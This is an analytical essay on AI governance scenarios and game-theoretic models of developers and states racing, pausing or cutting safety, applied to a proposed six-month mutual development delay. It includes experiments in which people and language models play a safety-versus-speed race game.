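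About 20 experts from academia, civil society and government commented on drafts between September 2024 and April 2025. The authors had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but they added a second ending to the Arms Race scenario because some experts thought that states might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time. The authors excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial bias, but this also excluded insiders who might have spotted options that outsiders miss. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also worked on AI 2027, so agreement between that scenario and this set isn't independent evidence for either.

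Parts of the set are already out of date. In Plateau, progress flattens by late 2026, but METR's November measurements show AI research skills improving rapidly. Progress could still stall later, but a planner should stop using that scenario's dates. The pause in Diplomacy has become more relevant since the laboratories began to discuss one, and its unstable ending could be a useful warning to signatories who haven't agreed how to restart.

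### What the British government chose instead

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also contains five scenarios. They differ on six uncertainties, which the office scores from 1 to 5. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the best systems are affordable. A 5 for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

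| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030. Even in Slow Burn, where capability scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Readers who take a 1 to mean "no better than today" would prepare for a future that the office doesn't consider plausible.

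The Centre for Future Generations considered job loss as a factor but dropped it, treating it as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The Government Office for Science included jobs under adoption in its first edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, and made them a separate uncertainty in 2026 after reviewers commented. Its scenarios would therefore be more useful to an employment ministry. Someone studying the mutual delay would get more from the Centre's scenarios, because their factors include whether one developer has a clear lead and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models.

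The five British scenarios assume that the government does not intervene, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change. The office that wrote them suggests testing a policy against all five, introducing sudden shocks, or choosing a preferred future and working back from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's four governance scenarios, in contrast, differ in what governments do. Neither organisation assigns probabilities to its scenarios.

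### Handling more than two factors

Morphological analysis starts with every combination of values for several factors and removes the ones that make no sense. Five factors with three values each give 3^5, or 243, combinations. Analysts can check pairs of values for contradictions instead of reading every combination. There are ten pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, so this takes 90 checks. Each pair of values appears in 27 combinations, so ruling out one pair leaves 216.

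A smaller version for the mutual delay has three factors:

- AI progress slows, continues or accelerates.
- Auditors can or can't detect a secret training run.
- There is no agreement, one among American companies, or one that also includes Chinese companies.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3, or 18, futures. Suppose the analyst decides that American and Chinese companies won't sign an agreement that nobody can check. That pair of values occurs once for each pace of progress, so three futures go and 15 remain. She might keep three of them:

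1. Progress slows, auditors can't detect secret training, and there is no agreement.
2. Progress continues, auditors can detect it, and only American companies sign.
3. Progress accelerates, auditors can detect it, and Chinese companies sign too.

Any two of these differ in at least two factors.

However, the excluded pair is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. By removing the pair, the analyst loses the future in which everyone signs and someone cheats, perhaps the one the signatories most need to think about. She should exclude a pair only if she can explain why it can't happen, and keep a list of what she removed.

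The Centre for Future Generations did this on a larger scale. It cut 25 candidate factors to nine, each either true or false, which gives 512 (2^9) combinations. One rule removed 128 of these by excluding an escalating rivalry between America and China in which AI hasn't automated AI research. That rule is open to doubt, because a government might start racing when it expects automation, before anyone has achieved it. Applying all four described exclusions would leave 210 combinations. The Centre then used judgement to group the remaining futures into ten main storylines, which it revised after the experts had commented.

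A small error in an exclusion rule can remove the wrong futures. One rule was meant to drop cases in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, because these cases were considered less useful for policy, not because they were considered unlikely. But the printed rule excludes open models combined with *inadequate* guardrails. Taken literally, it would remove the conditions behind the cyberattacks in Plateau and keep the harmless cases. Either version leaves 210 cases, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake. The finished scenarios follow the intended rule.

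For its first edition, the Government Office for Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 futures. It checked the outcomes against one another, which left 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Voting is quick, but it leaves "diverse" undefined, and the experts may have preferred the futures they found easiest to imagine.

### Choosing scenarios by computer

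Abdelwahed and colleagues use a search program, Polyscene, instead of a vote. It looks for as many different endings as a limited number of events can lead to.

An analyst first writes a model of the subject that lists the facts that can change, the events that can change them, what each event requires and what each actor wants. She then specifies what her organisation cares about, what it currently expects and which uncertainties, called drivers, should distinguish one scenario from another. A script fills in the starting situation from news and other data, and the analyst sets the maximum number of events in a story.

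A logic solver then searches the possible sequences of events. It rejects any in which facts contradict each other, an actor does something for no reason, or an event has no connection to the rest. Each story must also change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects. Of the remaining stories, the solver keeps one for each combination of driver values. Diversity is the number of different combinations, so two stories with the same ending count as one, even if different events lead to it.

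A simplified version of Shell's exercise illustrates the search. Its two drivers, whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region is at war, allow four endings. With at most three events, the model permits 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. Only two sequences pass all the tests. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. A divided cartel at war takes four events to reach, which is over the limit. The solver excludes a united cartel at peace because Shell already expected it, so a company using the program would have to add its own expected future to the set.

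The first trial covered six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With up to five events, Polyscene found eight of these combinations, which included wars between five of the pairs. Three of those five pairs had gone to war by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

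This result is weaker than it looks because the starting data already listed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that fought. Predicting war wherever relations were bad would have caught every war, with four false alarms instead of two. Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote the model after the wars had begun, and they don't treat the trial as a standalone test. All three wars were under way at once in June 2025, but no scenario contained more than two wars, even with seven events.

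The other trial concerned shipping routes. The Suez scenarios included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, which began in December 2023. They didn't include the factory stoppages that followed in Europe, because reaching a stoppage took more than five events. For Panama, the program correctly found that ships might divert, but it gave the cause as a blocked canal when the real cause was drought. The shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, which the program couldn't generate because the model didn't include railways.

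An AI version would need a list of actions developers and governments can take, and the program would never generate an action missing from that list. A list written in 2025 would probably have lacked Anthropic's 14-day pledge, for example. Polyscene is better suited to finding unexpected consequences of known actions.

### What language models can add

Polyscene doesn't use a language model, and its stories read like lists of events. Language models can write fluent scenarios in minutes, and Abdelwahed and colleagues cite a foresight exercise that used generative AI this way. They also cite research in which AI-written stories were often inconsistent, and they warn that invented facts make a scenario less credible. That research dates from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well do better.

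Fluent writing can make contradictions hard to notice. A draft might have every developer stop training in March, then have one release a model in July that it trained in May. It might also tell the same story under five titles. Asking for "five different futures" doesn't guarantee that their endings differ. Polyscene checks for this as part of how it constructs the scenarios.

A language model and a solver could be used together. The language model could suggest driving forces that the scenario writers had overlooked and help turn notes into a formal model. The solver would select the endings, and the language model would write up the events for a person to check. The person would still have to judge whether the formal model resembled the world, which is the hardest part of the work.

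### Who chooses the factors

A scenario set can't show futures that its authors' choices rule out. In the British set, the only scenario with a capability score of 5 has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. An official who used only this set would never see very rapid progress combined with international agreement, which supporters of a mutual delay hope for. The Diplomacy scenario in the Brussels set comes much closer to that combination.

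Defenders can reply that every method leaves things out and that scenario authors at least publish their factors. Outside experts can also object, as they did over Arms Race. The Government Office for Science says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios and encourages departments to write their own versions. These are good replies for readers with time to do that work. Readers without the time would do better to compare scenario sets from different organisations, since AI futures missing from one may appear in another.

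### Factors that move together

Crossing two factors, such as the speed of AI progress and whether one developer dominates, gives four scenarios, but they may not be equally likely. Suppose fast and gradual progress each have a 50 percent chance, and the chance that one developer dominates is 80 percent if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is gradual. Fast progress with a dominant developer and gradual progress without one then have a 40 percent chance each, while the other two scenarios have only 10 percent each. A planner who divides her time equally among the four spends half of it on two scenarios with a combined chance of 20 percent.

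In the British scores, capability and labour displacement have a correlation of about 0.76 across the five scenarios, so the set contains fewer than six independent uncertainties. The office describes how each uncertainty affects the others. Removing the correlation completely would require including some strange futures, such as one in which weak AI replaces most office workers.

Scenario writers usually defend including an unlikely combination of factors by saying that readers can still learn from one, and that scenarios aren't meant to be equally probable. This is reasonable if the writers explain how the factors interact. Morphological analysis helps rule out combinations that can't happen, but it only lets an analyst keep or delete a pair, so a combination with a 10 percent chance looks the same in the table as one with a 40 percent chance.

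### The pull of the middle

People who run scenario exercises often worry that readers will treat the middle scenario as the forecast and pay little attention to the others. The British set may encourage this, because it sorts its futures by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and "continues" sounds like the default.

The office states that the scenarios are not predictions. More helpfully, it puts two very different scenarios in the middle group. Global cooperation scores 5 in Augmented Growth and 1 in Transformation Economy, so an official who defaults to the middle group still has to ask whether an international delay is possible. A two-axis grid has no middle cell, but readers can still favour one corner.

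The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods for its scenarios because it wanted readers to take each future seriously. But readers who get no probabilities will probably supply their own, and they can easily give the middle scenario too much weight. Rough odds could work better, because an official who sees "30 percent" beside the middle scenario can tell that it probably won't happen.

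## Modelling developers who trade safety for speed

Scenarios can include one future in which developers cut corners and another in which they take care, without showing what would move developers from one to the other. Researchers study this with toy models, which are deliberately simple mathematical models that isolate one mechanism. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one that other researchers have since extended. In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and any team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

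### How much safety the leader can afford

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working as intended and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

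The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by cutting its safety by slightly more than 0.1. If μ is 10, cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

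Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the next team can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

- Let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
- Overtake, which is worth just under *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is better if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as possible without making overtaking the better choice, so it sets its safety level at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

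With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Its rival values the leader's victory at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and could overtake only with a safety below 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. The race still has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster. If enmity is only 0.2, the same lead allows total safety. The rival then values the leader's victory at 0.8 and could win only with a safety below 0.8, so it again has nothing to gain by overtaking.

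These choices form an equilibrium, a combination from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In another equilibrium, the rival takes no precautions and a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety of only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reducing their safety a little at a time in response to one another. Teams that start from total safety will stop at 0.4, so the formula describes the safest of several possible equilibria.

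When two teams have μ and *e* both equal to 1, the leader's safety is *D*. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average safety is one third and the risk of disaster is two thirds. This agrees with the general formula for *n* teams, 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), which holds when μ is no greater than *e*. With five teams the risk rises to 83 percent, because the top two are usually closer together. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between developers and encouraging them to merge.

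### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

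In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing. If all the teams choose the same safety, a team that knows nothing has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. Cutting its safety by a small amount *x* raises that chance by *x*/μ, and the team values winning over losing at *e* × *s*. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous in all the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is μ/(*e* × *n*), and if that is more than 1, the team chooses total safety. Once a team knows that a race is close, it can ignore the races it would have won easily, so it cuts safety further.

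When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. This is why private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in the second row. It also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

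The result holds on average, but some news can make a race safer. If everyone learns that the leader is far ahead, for example, that race becomes safe. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. An auditor might reduce this problem by telling the other signatories whether a company is complying, but not how good its unreleased models are.

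### Promising to give the winnings away

A windfall clause is a commitment by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added one to the race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. The winner gives away a share *t* of the prize, and *w* measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to those causes. If *w* is 0, the firm finds donating the money as good as keeping it, and if *w* is 1, it finds donating as bad as a disaster.

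The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *t* × *w*), because a firm has less reason to mind losing when the winner keeps less. If the firms in the earlier example, where the leader has a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, pledge half the prize to causes with a *w* of 0.2, enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it gives away half its winnings, because a disaster is much less likely. A pledge of 65 percent would allow total safety and raise the payoff to 0.87.

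Firms often gain by signing the clause before they know who will lead. With two firms, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, Bova and colleagues found that firms should be willing to pledge the entire prize if *w* is at most about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they should accept causes they like even less. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to commit alone.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would have no incentive to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead. This seems too optimistic given their own formulas. In the example with μ at 2, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 in 56 percent of races. Such a leader can choose total safety without any clause, so the clause only takes away part of its prize. They acknowledge that the clause leaves such a leader worse off but don't calculate how often this happens. Developers who want a windfall clause would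 therefore need to make it binding before anyone has a clear lead. Even that may not be enough because, as Bova and colleagues mention, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What this implies for a six-month delay

The formula for the leader's safety can also be expressed in months. If precautions slow a team down, the leader can spend its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, on them, up to the time total safety takes. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of the other signatory and seven months ahead of the nearest outsider, roughly where the AI Futures Project put Chinese developers in August 2026. With an enmity of 0.5 between all teams, the leader could spend 14 months on safety if it were competing only with the outsider, but competition from the other signatory reduces that to two.

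A mutual delay removes the tighter of these limits. Adding six months gives the leader eight months for safety, well within the 14. If total safety takes 20 months of work, the chance of disaster falls from 90 to 60 percent. If it takes 40 months, the chance falls only from 95 to 80 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, so any estimate of the benefit is little better than a guess.

Whatever that figure is, the outsider will try to overtake if its enmity is above 7/8 (the seven months it is behind, divided by the leader's eight months of safety work). An outsider that considers losing as bad as a disaster would win by doing less than a month of safety work. If total safety takes 20 months, the chance of disaster would then be over 95 percent, slightly worse than with no agreement. The case for a delay therefore depends partly on how the outsider feels about the signatories winning, which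 estimates of its technical progress don't measure.

The other signatory might also cheat. With total safety at 20 months, it values the leader's victory at 0.05 in the ordinary race and 0.2 under the delay, so it wants the agreement. But it could get almost 0.35 by secretly skipping enough safety work to win. If auditors catch it half the time, and the only penalty is a return to the ordinary race, cheating is worth the average of 0.35 and 0.05, which is 0.2, the same as complying.

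In this model, the chance of detection needed to prevent cheating equals the rival's enmity. A rival with an enmity of 1 gains nothing from the delay and will cheat unless detection is certain. If a windfall clause cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.28, as in the earlier example, auditors would need to catch only 28 percent of violations. Penalties would reduce the requirement further. Developers who doubt that anyone can reliably detect a secret training run therefore have especially good reason to consider sharing the prize.

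### A race that lasts many rounds

Teams in the first model choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Safe work costs *c*, while unsafe work costs nothing and is *s* times as fast (here *s* stands for speed, not safety). The developers share a benefit *b* from each round in proportion to their speed. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in a round without inspections.

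| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1.0 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Play unsafe | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2.0 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. However, a developer that always works unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that imitate one another instead of calculating the best choice. Each developer always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance of switching is 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × the difference in payoff)), where the difference is the other's payoff minus its own. A developer therefore has a 73 percent chance of copying one that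 earns 10 more and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Profitable strategies tend to spread, though mistakes and occasional experiments keep the others from vanishing for good.

In a short race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 is so large that the payoffs from single rounds hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. A developer that always plays unsafe finishes in about 67 rounds and, if it wins alone, earns 150 per round before allowing for the risk of disaster.

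| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe work |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe work |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe work |

In the middle row, everyone would be better off if everyone were safe, but a developer surrounded by safe rivals can still gain by cutting corners. Unsafe work tends to spread, even though universal safety would be better, when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 33 to 78 percent for *s* = 1.5. The lower boundary compares a population that is all safe with one that is all unsafe. The upper one compares the two strategies when each is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. Its formula contains a 3 because, ignoring speed and risk, an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins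 only half a prize in total against the two.

### When regulation helps or harms

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful between these two boundaries. They argue that below 33 percent, enforcing safety makes people worse off by slowing valuable work. Above 78 percent, developers become safe without regulation. With five developers instead of two, the upper boundary rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

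The argument against regulation at low risk is based only on the developers' payoffs. At a risk of 20 percent, each earns 60 by being unsafe and 50 by being safe. If every developer's disaster also harmed the public by 50 on the same scale, the expected harm would be 10 and the gain would disappear. Han and colleagues found that, in a short race, the boundaries don't move when a disaster also hurts the rival developer. But the public, unlike the rival, has no share in the prize. Anyone who expects AI accidents to hurt bystanders badly should want regulation at risks much lower than 33 percent.

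In a very long race, the prize is so distant that the payoffs from each round matter most. Without inspections, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if the risk of disaster is below 50 percent. Yet Han and colleagues calculate that developers who start safe and copy their rivals will displace the unsafe ones if the risk is above 25 percent. They therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races.

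This advice partly depends on a questionable assumption. In the payoff table, a developer that copies an unsafe rival bears none of the disaster risk, although it plays unsafe in every round except the first. If it bore the same risk as its rival, copying would take over only when that risk was above 50 percent, which is exactly when universal safety has a higher payoff. There would then be no reason to discourage copying, at least without inspections.

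Inspections also work differently in the two kinds of race. If inspectors catch a developer working unsafely, it loses its benefit for that round. In a long race, a 50 percent chance of being caught is enough for safe work to spread, even if unsafe work never causes a disaster. In a short race, losing a few units will not deter a developer that hopes to win 10,000. If the signatories to a six-month delay expect transformative AI soon, a fine for secret training will probably not deter anyone. They would need a penalty that threatens the prize, such as a ban on selling the resulting model.

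### What people do in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, and 340 finished. Each played a technology company competing with another participant, with payoffs of 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

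Only a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would play safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured by each player's choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups played unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and the groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

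The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe earns 59, including half the prize. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize and takes only a ninth of the maximum risk. Allowing for the chance of a setback, that player can expect about 103 when the maximum is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent, so a single unsafe move is very tempting in both cases.

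Players in the 10 percent group played unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more often than the others. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

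The other findings came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned. The strongest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after a rival had done so. Their odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to between 64 and 70 percent. In a different statistical model, which the researchers had planned for studying attitudes to risk, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). People who played unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

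The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step ahead multiplied a player's odds of playing unsafe by about 0.74, a barely significant effect (*p* = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do it again. Together, the measured factors explained only a small part of people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't show what caused each choice, because each choice could depend on everything earlier in the race.

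The players' reaction to rivals is probably the finding most relevant to the mutual delay. If one signatory appears to cheat, the others may follow even when they privately think the risk is too high. A false accusation could then do nearly as much damage as a real violation, so signatories would need a way to clear an innocent company quickly. But players risking £2 are in a very different position from executives with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

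### What language models do

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with records from 340 people. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
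| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models were more extreme than the average person, though in different directions, and they were also more predictable. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort the sequences of moves into eleven groups of similar play. People's sequences appeared in all eleven groups, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A model can also have almost the same average as people but play differently, as GPT-5.4-nano did. The program couldn't place about half of its sequences in any group.

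Comparing hundreds of different people with one model playing copies of itself exaggerates the difference in variety. A single person who played 60 times would probably also look less varied than a crowd. Still, if several AI companies relied on the same model for strategic advice, they might all race or all hold back, while independent managers would be more likely to disagree.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When they showed it correct figures for the current round, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent. More capable models may do much better, but a researcher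 would have to test them before treating their moves as strategy.

The models' play also depended on how the researchers described them. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which resembles a fear of falling behind. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large gambles, it instead played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for developers would therefore need to show that their conclusions hold under several descriptions.

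### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

In the first model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, however much the teams know, so this is one of the safer conclusions to act on. Extra competitors increase the danger in both models, except for strong teams that know only their own capability. The finding that information is dangerous is less reliable because it applies to teams that can't make agreements, and agreeing to a mutual delay depends on information.

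Both models assume that safety slows developers down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to work well. This would make the race less dangerous. For example, if the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down, a rival gains nothing by going below 0.3, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

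Other missing features could make the race more dangerous. The teams in the first model know exactly how safe their own AI is, but real developers can easily be overconfident. If the second team overrates its own safety by 0.1, it overestimates the benefit of overtaking, and the leader has to lower its safety from 0.4 to 0.2. The models also leave out safety discoveries that one team could share with the others, and states that could sabotage a rival or impose a moratorium.

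Overconfidence could also undermine the mutual delay. In the example with the outsider seven months behind, the leader could spend up to 14 months on safety and needed only eight. If the outsider overrates its own safety by the equivalent of three months of work, that limit falls to eight months. If it is any more overconfident, it will try to overtake, even though its enmity is only 0.5.

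## Modelling rival states that can race, pause or sabotage

In the models of competing developers, a team could choose only how careful to be. A government has more drastic options, such as ordering its companies to stop or attacking a rival's data centres. Researchers who model the rivalry between states, usually the United States and China, disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain either side. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the options their models allow.

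### When waiting offers no protection

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *p* the AI works as intended and produces a prize worth *V*. Otherwise a disaster costs each state *D*. Tan expects AGI to let the leader dominate the follower, so in the simplest version the winner takes everything:

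- The leader expects *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*.
- The follower expects −(1 − *p*) × *D*.

A state deploys if leading is better than following. A disaster would harm both states equally, whichever state's AI failed, so its size cancels out of the comparison and gives neither state a reason to wait. A state will deploy as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/*p*.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which both sides survive if neither attacks, so waiting is worth about 0. Here *p* is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, raising *D* from 10 to 20 raises that threshold from 12 to 22, while the threshold for deploying AGI stays at 2.

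A state with no rival would also wait until AGI was worth 12 or 22, because it would count the disaster as a cost of deploying. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". For example, if *V* is 6 and *D* is 10, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower expects to lose 5. Each state therefore prefers to deploy first, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A larger *D* widens this region. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

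Safety research raises *p* over time in this model. If a year's work gives a 50 percent chance of safe AI, another six months at the same rate raises it to 65 percent. With *D* at 10, the suicide region shrinks from 2–12 to about 1.5–7. A mutual six-month delay would therefore help, though the lower threshold also falls because a safer AI is more tempting to deploy. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment, so these thresholds don't determine how long the states would wait.

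### The assumption that makes disaster irrelevant

The result depends on each state assuming that, if it waits, its rival will deploy. Tan justifies this assumption by starting the analysis when the race is already under way. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q*, and has the same chance of success, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. For *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, this is 2 + (1 − *q*)*D*.

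| Chance that the rival deploys | Threshold when *D* is 10 | Threshold when *D* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 |
| 0% | 12 | 22 |

The size of the disaster matters once the rival might hold back. This weakens Tan's argument that "warning shots", accidents that fall short of a global catastrophe, won't slow the race. An accident that only made *D* look larger would change nothing in the first row. But it might also convince each government that the other was frightened enough to stop, which would move both down the table.

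*D* also matters if one state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of success and its rival's 40 percent, its threshold is 0 when *D* is 10 and −2 when *D* is 20. It would then be better off deploying even a worthless AI than letting its rival go first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. The formula also covers the opposite case, which Tan doesn't pursue. If the state gives its rival a 60 percent chance, its thresholds are 4 and 6, so a larger disaster makes it more patient.

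Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work and proposes changing the payoffs. If the follower received about 45 percent of the prize, the threshold for *D* = 10 would rise to 22, the level at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. The leader could also post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. Under Tan's formula, the deposit must be 20, or twice *D*, but the leader loses it only if the AI fails. If the leader lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan describes, a deposit of 10 would be enough. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, so this works better for smaller disasters.

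Inspections would help early in the race by showing each state that the other was still far from AGI. Near the end of the race they could backfire, because a state that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

### When a pause reduces the danger

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting each state choose between racing and pausing. Their model has five variables:

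- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the laggard.
- σ is the amount of uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the leader's advantage decides who wins.
- *s* is the winner's chance of keeping control of its AI, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced. The 15 percent risk from racing is an estimate informed by surveys of AI researchers.
- *W* is the advantage of winning, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
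- *C* is the cost to each state of an uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), when a safe victory is worth 1.

A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability.

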